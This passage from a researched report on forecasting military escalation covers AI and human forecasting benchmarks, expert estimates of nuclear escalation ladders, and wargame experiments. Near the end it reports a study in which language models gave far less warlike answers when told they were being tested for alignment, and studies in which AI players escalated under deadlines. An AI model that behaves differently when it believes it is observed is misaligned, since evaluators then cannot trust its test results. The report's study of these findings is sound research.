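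ForecastBench shows the same trend, although superforecasters had been ahead of the best AI systems on it. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The comparison therefore depends on how well the test adjusts for differences in question difficulty. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem, and by the summer they had produced almost the same result.

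Another criticism concerns the ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, for which forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters scored worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it once the analysis allowed for the large number of entrants. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either, so this result doesn't show that the AI systems are worse than people. But some of the skill on those questions may come from the market price, and there may be no market to consult in a fast-moving crisis at sea.

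Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI's main advantage is speed, because it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A year earlier, he doubted that AI could compete with the best human forecasters. He still finds AI forecasters too confident at times and prone to miss connections that a person would make. He also points out that a single probability is of limited use to a decision-maker, who needs to know what would make the outcome more or less likely.

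These tournaments combine questions on many subjects. Epoch AI reports that ForecastBench draws some questions from a database of armed conflict and others from financial and economic data, so an overall score is a poor measure of skill at judging escalation. The human competitors are also unusually skilled forecasters, whereas an ordinary duty officer who has to approve an AI system's assessment probably forecasts more like the officials in Friedman's survey.

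### Predicting a rise in violence

Competitions that deal only with armed conflict are closer to the admiral's problem. VIEWS, a research project that forecasts political violence, has run two. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) explains that entrants in the first predicted changes in the number of battle deaths, while entrants in the second predicted the number itself and their uncertainty about it. Entrants in the second had to submit forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the period began, so they could not fit their models to the events they were forecasting.

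The organisers compared the entries with simple forecasts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) lists one that predicts no deaths anywhere, one that repeats the last observed number, and one that uses a country's past twelve months as the range of what may come next. Such forecasts can be hard to beat on average, because violence usually continues at about its present level. Suppose a country has 100 deaths a month for eleven months and 1,000 in the twelfth. A forecast of no change gives no warning of the jump, but it is wrong only once, by 900. A model that predicts the jump correctly but also predicts three similar jumps that don't happen is wrong by 2,700 in total.

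Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested escalation more directly by having models predict whether deaths in a country's conflicts over a thirty-day period would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. Deaths passed that threshold in 132 of 660 test cases from 22 countries. A simple statistical model received figures on recent violence but not the country's name. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, received only the country's name and the dates.

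Nemkova measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that prove right with the share of escalations that a forecaster catches. A forecaster who never gives a warning scores 0. The statistical model scored 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33, the same as predicting escalation every time. The language models' forecasts seemed to depend on the country rather than the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries that get the least news coverage relative to the violence they suffer. GPT-4o predicted none in 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, and so missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. Adding recent figures on violence to the prompt lowered both language models' overall scores.

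The winning model wasn't very good either. Based on the rates Nemkova reports, it gave about 256 warnings, of which about 78 were right, and missed about 54 escalations. It was correct in 65% of cases, whereas always predicting no escalation would have been correct in 80%. How useful its warnings are depends on how much harm a false alarm does. An aid agency deciding where to store food might accept two false alarms for each correct warning, but an admiral who puts her crews on alert each time could alarm the other side.

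The language models in this test are much weaker than the systems that nearly matched professional forecasters in 2026, and they were given little information, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. No human forecasters took part. The test also defines escalation more narrowly than a government would. It counts a rise from 100 deaths to 140 even if neither side thinks it has crossed a line, but not the first use of a new weapon if it kills few people.

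*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tracked more recent AI models' forecasts as the 2026 war between the United States and Iran unfolded. Before the fighting, the models mainly expected a diplomatic settlement. One model reasoned that because talks were continuing during the American military build-up, the build-up was a form of pressure rather than a sign of a final decision for war. Once the strikes began, the models stopped expecting an early diplomatic success and came to expect a costly stalemate. The researchers conclude that the models did not simply assume that military escalation would continue. But the early answers show the opposite danger, of treating military preparations as bargaining when they could also have been preparations for war.

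## Expert estimates of nuclear escalation

Researchers cannot check forecasts of nuclear war against a series of outcomes, because only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and in 1945 Japan did not know that they existed. They can still ask experts for probabilities, measure how much the answers differ, and test whether each expert's answers are consistent with one another. The Carnegie Endowment did this in an April 2025 pilot study, which is the source of the escalation ladder described earlier.

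### From a clash to an attack on the United States

Carnegie held three one-day workshops in 2024, on American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Each had twelve to fourteen participants, including nuclear and country specialists, skilled forecasters and a few psychologists. In total, thirty-six people took part, including one who attended two workshops and another who attended all three. Participants in each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029.

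One of the North Korean crises is an action-reaction cycle like the one at the reef, but with far more dangerous weapons. The United States announces that it will station nuclear warheads in South Korea. During an allied exercise two months later, North Korea fires missiles at allied aircraft and misses. The allies destroy the missile battery, killing twelve soldiers. North Korea then strikes the air base chosen for the warheads, killing thirteen people.

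The ladder has five levels, in ascending order: a hundred further deaths, an alert, nuclear use by the adversary, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state, which the study treats as all-out war. Participants had to estimate the chance of each step up. They could also add shortcuts, such as a jump from an alert straight to American nuclear use. A crisis can pass through or skip each of the four lower levels, so there are sixteen (2⁴) possible routes to all-out war. The chance of each route is the product of the chances of its steps, and the chance of all-out war is the sum of the chances of all the routes.

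### How small differences multiply

If there are no shortcuts and every step has the same chance p, the chance of reaching the top is p⁵.

| Chance at each step | Chance of reaching the top |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 50% | 1 in 32 |

Two experts who say 10% and 20% sound as if they roughly agree, but their totals differ by a factor of 32.

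The smallest totals are the least believable, because a single shortcut that the expert overlooked can be more likely than the whole chain of steps. If an expert gives each of five steps a 1% chance, her total is one in ten billion. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that a false alarm takes the crisis straight to the last step, the true total is about ten thousand times higher than her estimate.

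The steps also share causes. Suppose an expert thinks the leaders are equally likely to be cautious, giving each step a 1% chance, or reckless, giving each step a 10% chance. Her average for a step is 5.5%, and multiplying that across five steps gives about one in two million. The correct probability is the average of one in ten billion if the leaders are cautious and one in 100,000 if they are reckless, which is about one in 200,000. Her estimate is too low because she used 5.5% at every step. After the first step occurs, the leaders are probably reckless, so she should raise her estimate for the next step to about 9%.

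Carnegie's researchers accept that there is probably no real difference between an estimate of one in ten billion and one of one in a quadrillion, since both mean that the expert doesn't expect the event to happen. But they consider the gap between one in 100,000 and one in ten billion meaningful, because skilled forecasters can generally tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance. That gap would matter for policy. If an all-out war killed 100 million people, the higher figure would imply 1,000 expected deaths per crisis and the lower one 0.01. However, forecasters showed this skill on questions whose outcomes became known, and nobody knows whether it extends to an American president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

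### Far apart on the risk, sure of the route

For one of the Chinese crises, participants' estimates of the probability of all-out war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once every second, all-out war would take eleven seconds on average to occur according to one participant's estimate, and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe according to another's. The estimates varied so much that the researchers couldn't establish whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than crises with Russia or China.

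In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it was to foresee the course of a crisis, but their estimates implied much more confidence. Given that an all-out war happened, the average participant's estimates implied a probability of 0.70 to 0.75 for a single route to it, compared with 0.0625 if all sixteen routes were equally likely. Yet participants disagreed about which route was most likely, with five to eight different answers in every crisis. In one North Korean crisis, a participant was 99.999% sure that an all-out war, if it happened, would come straight from the opening clash, while another was certain that it would pass through every step of escalation.

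This looks like overconfidence, even without a war to check the estimates against. If twelve experts split evenly among six favourite routes, at most two can be right, yet each gives their own favourite a more than 70% chance. Officials are similarly overconfident on questions with known answers.

The form may explain part of the gap between what people said and what they wrote, because it had room for only one set of probabilities. An expert might be torn between two pictures of a crisis, one in which route A is ten times as likely as route B and one in which the reverse is true. Her overall view is fifty-fifty, but if she fills in the form using the first picture, which she slightly prefers, she gives route A 91%. Carnegie decided not to ask for a margin of uncertainty around each probability because some participants were already struggling with conditional probabilities.

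Anyone who added no shortcuts put 100% on the step-by-step route, whether they meant to or not. This can't be the whole explanation, because among participants who added at least one shortcut, those who added more were no less confident in their favourite route. The researchers leave open whether the spoken doubts or the written numbers are closer to the truth.

### After the first nuclear weapon

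In about two-thirds of cases, participants' figures implied that a nuclear war would be most likely to end after the adversary's first use, less likely to end after American use, and least likely to end in all-out war. Carnegie calls this optimism, but the label depends only on the order of the three probabilities. Someone who gave the three endings 40%, 33% and 27% would count as an optimist despite seeing a 27% chance that a nuclear war would become all-out.

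The definition of nuclear use may also have made participants look more optimistic. It covered any detonation outside the adversary's territory, including a test over the sea, and participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way for a conflict to turn nuclear. They generally doubted that the United States would respond to one with a nuclear weapon. Their estimates are therefore a weaker guide to what would happen after a nuclear attack on a city or an army.

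Participants also disagreed about whether the original dispute would still matter after the first use of a nuclear weapon. One expert on the North Korean panel expected the four crises to develop differently before first use and identically afterwards. Another expected three of the four to develop almost identically before first use and differently afterwards. If the first expert is right, a government could plan for the aftermath of first use without knowing what dispute had led to the war.

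### A survey of 151 people

The Carnegie study found no relationship between participants' fields and their estimates, but it had so few participants, and their estimates varied so widely, that it could easily have missed one. A larger study did find a difference. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The survey was a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risks.

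| Group | Median estimate | Range of the middle half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| The public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The disagreement is large, but much smaller than in the workshops. One likely reason is that people gave a single overall figure, so their differences didn't multiply from step to step. Experts and superforecasters also had more time, typically spending nine hours on two questionnaires. Neither study asked people to judge the same crisis both ways, so it isn't clear which method better reflects what they really believe. Estimating a chain of steps makes people think about how a war would come about, but it magnifies every error. With a direct estimate, the reasoning isn't visible, and people may simply choose a number that sounds sensible.

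The experts' 5% over about twenty years is roughly one chance in 400 each year, and the superforecasters' 1% is one in 2,000. The record since 1945 is little help in choosing between these estimates, because the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe from 1945 to 2024 would have been 82% at the experts' rate and 96% at the superforecasters' rate.

The superforecasters' record on other questions does not settle the matter either. In an earlier tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks.

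Checking forecasts for coherence, as Tetlock suggested, did catch some errors. For example, some respondents gave a risk of catastrophe that was lower than their overall estimate both if an event happened and if it didn't, which is impossible. Williams and colleagues discarded answers that were incoherent or contradicted the respondent's written reasons. These made up less than 5% of forecasts, but a third of respondents had given at least one.

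### What would change the risk

Williams and colleagues also asked experts how various events would change their estimates. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and would multiply their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2.3 if it did. As with FutureSearch's law on AI, that increase reflects both what the invasion would cause and what it would reveal about the world. For the questions about policies, the researchers told respondents to count only the effects of the policy itself, just as the northern admiral wants to know the effects of her frigate itself.

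In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2025) gathered estimates from twenty experts and forecasters, who put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030 at 1.3%. They put it at 3.4% if the United States stationed nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1% if it didn't. Hu, Kamel and Story call such deployments the most consequential amplifier of risk. But the United States would be most likely to deploy the weapons when relations were already very bad, so part of the difference may come from the crisis that prompted the deployment.

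The study's model also assumes that regional crises affect the nuclear risk only by making these deployments more likely. If China took control of Taiwan, the chance of a deployment would be 38%, and the nuclear risk would be 0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1%, or 2.0%. That is surprisingly low for a war over Taiwan, but it follows from the assumption, which caps the risk at 3.4% even if a deployment is certain. Hu and colleagues warn against treating the results as standalone estimates. They add that the model may miss feedback between one side's deployments and the other's fears, which is the action-reaction cycle.

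### Forecasts during the war in Ukraine

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk that someone in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. It combined the views of eight forecasters into a chain with four parts:

- a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia
- an 18% chance that it would include a strike on London
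- a 25% chance that a well-informed person would fail to leave in time
- a 78% chance that someone still there would die

Multiplying these gives about 24 in a million. Samotsvety left out the highest and lowest individual estimates, which differed by a factor of more than a million. Including them would have reduced the result to about 3 in a million, one-eighth as much.

Later that month, thirteen forecasters with strong records put the chance of a full-scale nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States in 2022 at 0.35%. According to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), they thought a false alarm or an accident was a more likely cause than a clash that escalated step by step. On Carnegie's ladder, a war that began with a false alarm would probably count as a shortcut, and participants did not have to include shortcuts.

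The same forecasters put the chance of a nuclear detonation in Ukraine that year at 1% or less. By October the war was going badly for Russia, and Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. American intelligence reportedly put the chance at 50% if Ukraine encircled Russian troops at Kherson. Samotsvety soon corrected its figures because it had made a mistake in combining the forecasts, and about two weeks later called them somewhat out of date.

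Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, which counts only slightly against the 16%.

### Useless or useful?

The case for ignoring such numbers is strong. A government choosing between two moves needs to know which is more dangerous, and the difference may be modest, like the threefold rise that worried Blinken. If experts' estimates vary too much for researchers to rank a North Korean crisis against a Chinese one, they are too imprecise to detect the effect of sending one more frigate. Carnegie's researchers themselves conclude that forecasting won't reliably show how a course of action would change the risk.

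James Acton and his co-authors still reject giving up on such estimates. In March 2022, Acton had publicly doubted efforts to estimate the likelihood of nuclear use. They now argue that the wide spread in the study's estimates reflects how poorly anyone understands escalation, and that leaders would find this easier to overlook without numbers. This is only partly convincing, because some of the spread probably comes from the method. Multiplying probabilities magnifies disagreement, not everyone was comfortable with probabilities, and nuclear specialists imagined a faster war than the forecasters did.

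However, numerical estimates can help people see where they disagree. A nuclear expert who reviewed Samotsvety's London forecast arrived at a risk about ten times as high. Roughly a factor of three came from the expert's doubt that people would leave the city in time, which has little to do with Russia. Two people who only called the risk "low" or "worrying" would probably never have discovered this. The Carnegie workshops revealed disagreements about routes and about control after first use, but did little to explain why the overall estimates were so far apart.

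Carnegie therefore advises leaders to ask for the range of individual estimates behind any agreed figure, and to ask each adviser, separately if possible, how escalation would most probably happen. If two of the northern admiral's advisers say 5%, but one fears a collision at night and the other a deliberate southern attack, their agreement is partly a coincidence. Keeping the ships further apart would make a collision less likely but might do nothing to prevent an attack.

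### Where the experts agreed

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on where to reduce it. Carnegie calculated how much the chance of all-out war would fall if the chance of one step towards it fell by 1%. The percentage fall depends only on the share of the total risk that involves that step. If the share is 60%, halving the chance of the step cuts the total risk by 30%, whether that total is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

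By this measure, preventing any of the last three steps, from a nuclear alert upwards, was most valuable, and the ranking was fairly consistent across the workshops. If the chain had no shortcuts, preventing any of the five steps would be equally valuable, but the later steps matter more because several routes lead to them. When the researchers asked for a practical way to make this step less likely, participants often struggled to name one for their own most important step, and they probably recommended what they would have recommended before the exercise.

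Early nuclear alerts seemed a more practical target. Participants' estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that an adversary's nuclear alert, if one occurred, would come before the conflict had killed a hundred people. Governments can also learn from real alerts, such as the one Russia announced three days after invading Ukraine. The United States and NATO left their own alert levels unchanged. But alerts are hard to interpret. Participants thought a government might order one to protect its weapons, frighten its opponent or impress its own public.

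Participants in all three workshops also favoured hotlines and other ways to communicate in a crisis. In the larger survey, a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states ranked first among six general policies. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster thought 15%. Sceptics replied that some governments had left existing hotlines unanswered or might use a new one to mislead.

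Another of the six policies would have the five recognised nuclear powers jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and suspend the use of high-risk models there. The median expert expected this to reduce the risk by 20%, the same reduction as from a review of each country's safeguards against accidental launch. Superforecasters expected a 7% reduction.

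## Wargames and scenario experiments with human decision-makers

In the Carnegie workshops, experts judged how likely other people were to escalate an imaginary crisis, whereas players in a wargame must decide whether to escalate. An article in War on the Rocks describes wargames as structured settings for examining human judgement under uncertainty and competitive pressure. They mostly record choices. A team that fires on a ship may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it well and accepted it. The designers often can't tell which, because a made-up crisis has no true risk to compare the team's judgement with.

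### From one game to a hundred

In a traditional wargame about the reef, one group would play the northern government and another the southern. Each would choose a move, umpires would decide the result, and both groups would respond to it. This reproduces an action-reaction cycle, but no two games follow the same path. If the north opens fire in one game and negotiates in the next, the difference could be due to a new weapon, the defence minister's temper or something the south did an hour earlier.

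In an experimental wargame, many groups face the same crisis, with one condition varied at random. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs such games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told The Record that she divides people into groups of four to six, who take roles such as head of state and discuss the crisis like a National Security Council. To keep the groups comparable, she and other designers often leave out the live opponent, so every team faces the same second crisis whatever it did in the first. These games therefore study individual decisions like those in an action-reaction cycle, but not how two sides react to each other.

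In a survey experiment, each person reads a short scenario alone, with one detail varied at random, and answers questions about it. There is no discussion and little pressure, but the samples can be much larger than in a wargame. If about half the participants favour force, a wargame comparing 24 teams with 24 others has a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points, so it may miss a fairly large effect. A survey experiment with 350 people in each group has a margin of about 7 points.

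### Confidence and attack

Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Overconfidence in Wargames*, had about 200 people play national leaders in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before the game, the players predicted how well they would do compared with the others. Their average prediction was better than was possible for the group as a whole, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

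The study also found no link between testosterone and expectations when men and women were analysed separately. More recent evidence from outside security research also counts against a simple hormonal explanation. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* describes a large randomised trial in which a dose of testosterone had no detectable effect on men's risk aversion or on seven other measures, such as trust and generosity.

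Confidence was not randomly assigned in the diamond game, so players who like attacking may also be people who overrate themselves. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) similarly found that, in hypothetical crises, people who were more confident in their chosen policy chose more aggressive ones, but confidence was not randomly assigned there either. If confidence does make people more aggressive, the overconfidence of Friedman's officials is more worrying, because it would affect what they do as well as what they believe.

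Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, came closer to testing cause and effect by randomly giving some teams a reason for confidence. In their game, 580 players in 115 teams each played the cabinet of a nuclear power whose equally strong neighbour had just seized a border region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, and some learned that the neighbour had one that could do the same to them.

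| What the team had been told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only we have the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides have it | 38% | 11% |
| Only they have it | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side has it | 28% | 0% |

The teams that were only vulnerable used no nuclear weapons, and in the second scenario they were the least likely to go on alert. Some players explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. Many theorists had expected vulnerable teams to be the dangerous ones, because a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them first.

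The difference in alerts could easily be due to chance, since 41% and 28% correspond to only about twelve and eight teams. The result for nuclear use is firmer, although it also rests on few teams. About nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If half of all teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had it is less than 1 in 500.

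Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which is harder to establish. The players were told in their briefing that the cyber weapon had a high probability of success, so a team that relied on it was partly believing what it had been told. The researchers deliberately made the weapon unrealistically powerful, so that if it had no effect, a weaker one probably wouldn't either. Many teams used the weapon even though they were also told that nobody knew how long its effect would last. When only one side had the weapon, 45% of the teams with it used it in the first scenario and 82% in the second.

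Vulnerability created a different danger because some teams protected their ability to retaliate by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a cyber attack on its command network succeeded, even without a nuclear attack.

### A collision, a storm and a drone

Threats and force are supposed to make an opponent give way by worsening the consequences of resisting. They can also make the opponent more determined, an effect Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) call provocation in *Coercion and Provocation*. They gave 1,761 Americans recruited online a scenario about a dispute with China over military flights in the East China Sea. Among those who also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed the pilot, 64% were willing to use military force, compared with 40% of those who read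 only about the dispute.

An attack also reveals something about the attacker, so people might reasonably become more hawkish after one. To separate this from the effect of being harmed, the researchers described a Chinese plane making several dangerous passes close to an American one. In one version the planes nearly collided, and in another they collided on the third pass and the American pilot died. The Chinese pilot behaved the same way in both, and respondents drew similar conclusions about China's intentions and strength, but those who read about the collision wanted a more escalatory response.

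Another group read that an American pilot had died when his plane crashed in a storm during a patrol. A death alone didn't make them more willing to stand firm. It seems to have mattered whether the pilot died in a confrontation.

At the reef, a southern captain who makes the same reckless pass every week could get an angry note one week and a military response the next, depending on whether the ships collide. The northern admiral would forecast her own public's reaction better from the damage than from the captain's intentions. The southern government may not expect that reaction, because it knows its captain was following the usual orders.

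The respondents were members of the public, and ministers might be calmer. But ministers have to consider the public's reaction, which they help to shape. Using evidence from China, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (2022) that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A northern minister who makes a speech about the collision may therefore find it harder to let the matter drop.

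In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg tested whether losing a drone, which kills no one, provokes people less than losing a crewed aircraft. Groups of national security professionals played wargames in which a rival shot down one or the other, with everything else the same. The groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a survey experiment supported the result.

A navy would not necessarily make the reef safer by replacing its crews with drones, because governments may send drones on missions they would consider too dangerous for people. If losing a drone leads to escalation half as often as losing a crewed aircraft, but the north loses three times as many, the number of escalations rises by half.

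### Experienced players and the nuclear threshold

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified records of 26 wargames played by American officials and other experts during the Cold War. He reports that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. Fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain this reluctance, so concerns about reputation, precedent or morality probably mattered too. Surveys of the American public have found more willingness to use nuclear weapons.

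The players in Schneider and colleagues' wargame also showed more restraint than the results for the cyber weapon might suggest. In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and none used a nuclear weapon. After the invasion, 85% ordered air attacks and 81% put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 37% sent troops into the other country and 9% used nuclear weapons. Many players wrote that they wanted to get their territory back without a nuclear war.

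In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with 214 people from military, government, intelligence and academic backgrounds, divided into 48 teams. The players advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan, where large numbers of small Chinese militia boats faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. Their instructions were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. They also recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained.

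Neither made a detectable difference to the experts' decisions. With so few teams, the game could have missed a substantial effect, but it is still surprising that the weapon's accuracy had no clear effect on advice about when to use it. In the scenario for the next move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's recommendation, and it had misfired, killing or injuring Chinese militia members. China's response did affect the teams' choices, which differed depending on whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo.

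CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a similar result from randomised crisis simulations in early 2023, whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. How much AI a rival power used had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Experienced players seem to pay more attention to what a rival does than to the technology it has, although Schneider and colleagues' cyber weapon was evidently powerful enough to be an exception.

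In Lamparth and colleagues' game, teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move had a 94% chance of doing so again in the second, after the misfire. Teams that began with de-escalatory actions had a 65% chance of choosing aggressive ones in the second move. The southern government could therefore learn something about the northern cabinet from the cabinet's first decision, but early restraint would be a weak guarantee of later restraint.

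### Can a group correct its members?

Governments rarely leave decisions about war to one person, which might protect them from individual errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this with three biases that tend to make people more hawkish:

- Reactive devaluation is thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The northern cabinet might reject a plan to share the fishing grounds that it would have been happy to propose itself.
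- Intentionality bias is the tendency to assume that harm was deliberate. A cabinet with this bias would treat a collision at sea as an attack.
- Risk-seeking in the face of losses is a preference for a gamble over a certain loss. Suppose the north can give up three fishing grounds, or take a gamble with an 80% chance of losing four and a 20% chance of losing none. The gamble costs 3.2 grounds on average, but many people would take it.

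Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. It made little difference whether a leader decided or the members decided together, and diverse groups were about as biased as groups with similar members. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022) that the findings challenge the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making".

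Averaging a group's views reduces errors that its members make in different directions, but these biases push most people the same way. Suppose each of six ministers overestimates the south's hostility by 15 points on average, and their individual errors vary around that with a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging their views reduces the random part to about 8 points (20/√6), but the shared 15 points remain.

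Groups may still help in other ways, since one minister may know that the southern navy is short of fuel or remember a similar incident. The participants were also not real ministers, who would have staff, more time and perhaps a professional sceptic. But the experiments suggest that the northern president shouldn't be reassured just because everyone in the room agrees that the collision was deliberate.

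### Anger, stress, haste and lack of sleep

In Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang's survey, avoiding a deadly conflict was respondents' most important consideration overall. But the attack and the collision made them care more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, and less about the risk of war. This looks like anger, although the researchers didn't directly try to make people angry.

Jennifer Lerner and colleagues tested how emotion affects estimates of risk in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they prompted some of 973 Americans to focus on what made them angry about the attacks, and others on what made them afraid. The frightened people then gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry people did. Angry and frightened officials might therefore disagree about the danger after reading the same reports,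 but the experiment tested ordinary citizens judging terrorism, not officials judging a rival's next move.

The clearest evidence on time pressure, stress and fatigue comes from outside security research, mostly from gambles and card games. Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann found in *Tempus Fugit* (2013) that a time limit made people more cautious about possible losses but did not change their attitude to possible gains. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 studies in *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016) and found that stressed people took somewhat more risks and made somewhat worse decisions. William Killgore and colleagues (2006) kept 34 volunteers awake for two days and had them play a card game. The volunteers tended to choose the decks that bring heavy losses, which rested players learn to avoid.

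*No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* used hair samples from young adults to measure long-term levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. These levels were unrelated to how the participants divided money with another player or to how small an offer they would accept. The finding concerns long-term stress, so it doesn't show how an officer would decide just after their ship came under fire.

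Haste made people more cautious about losses, while stress and lack of sleep made them less cautious, so these results don't support a general rule that pressure makes people reckless. They are also hard to apply to a crisis. In a gamble, everyone can see which option is safe, but at the reef the safe option depends on whether the south is afraid or testing for weakness. Even if tiredness made an admiral take more risks, no one could predict from that which order she would give.

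The one-minute button game doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody played it with an hour to think.

### Language models in the same games

Language models now play crisis games as well, and armed forces are developing such models to advise senior officials. In Lamparth and colleagues' comparison, models from 2023 and 2024 chose many of the same actions as the experts, but the discussions they wrote for simulated teams contained little disagreement. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the models' decisions, which makes them poor substitutes for human players, whose characters affect what they decide.

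Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never made a concession or withdrew, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, becoming much more willing to escalate as time ran out. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected escalation in their game between two nuclear powers, but the AI players at first avoided war, although they did carry out nuclear demonstrations.

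Small changes to a model's instructions can greatly affect how much it escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) told a small model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, which cut its average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. But the study didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their other aims, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better advice, since a model that always recommended conceding would also score very well.

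In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war in 32 situations. The average answer was about 21 out of 100, but it fell to 7 when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The models also gave less weight to the chance of winning when the prompt included that sentence. A navy that tests a model with such a prompt could get much more peaceful answers than its officers would get in a crisis.

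### What a game can't reproduce

Players know that nobody will die, which makes it easier to use a nuclear weapon but also easier to accept defeat, so it isn't obvious which way this distorts their choices. Schneider and colleagues argue that hours of discussion draw people in more than a survey can, and cite Schelling's recollection that players came to see a game as real, or as something that could become real. Even so, a player absorbed in a game may not feel what a leader would feel if her own family lived in the target city.

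This is a particular problem for the finding that vulnerable teams held back. The fact that 9% used nuclear weapons doesn't mean that 9% of governments would. Comparisons between teams are usually more trustworthy than such raw percentages, because all the teams share the same artificial setting. But real danger might affect behaviour in one condition more than in another. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate could be much stronger in a real crisis, while confidence in a cyber weapon might be about the same.

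Designers also influence the results through the options they offer. Schneider and colleagues' teams chose from a list of 16 actions, and Lamparth and colleagues' game had 21 across its two moves. A team might order a nuclear alert partly because it is on the list, whereas a real cabinet would have to think of it or hear it from a general. A list can also leave out a face-saving compromise that would have ended the crisis.

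Researchers can rarely check a wargame's results against real events, especially if the game involves nuclear weapons, but smaller incidents offer some comparison. In June 2019, Iran shot down an unmanned American drone, and President Trump called off a planned strike, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia and within a week killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Both responses fit Lin-Greenberg's result, but they are weak evidence for it because so much else had changed in those six months.

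## Experiments in which AI advises people on military tasks

A northern admiral with a decision-support system has to decide how much to trust its advice, which players in most wargames don't have to do. Several recent experiments test how people use AI advice in military tasks, though most of the tasks are far simpler than a crisis.

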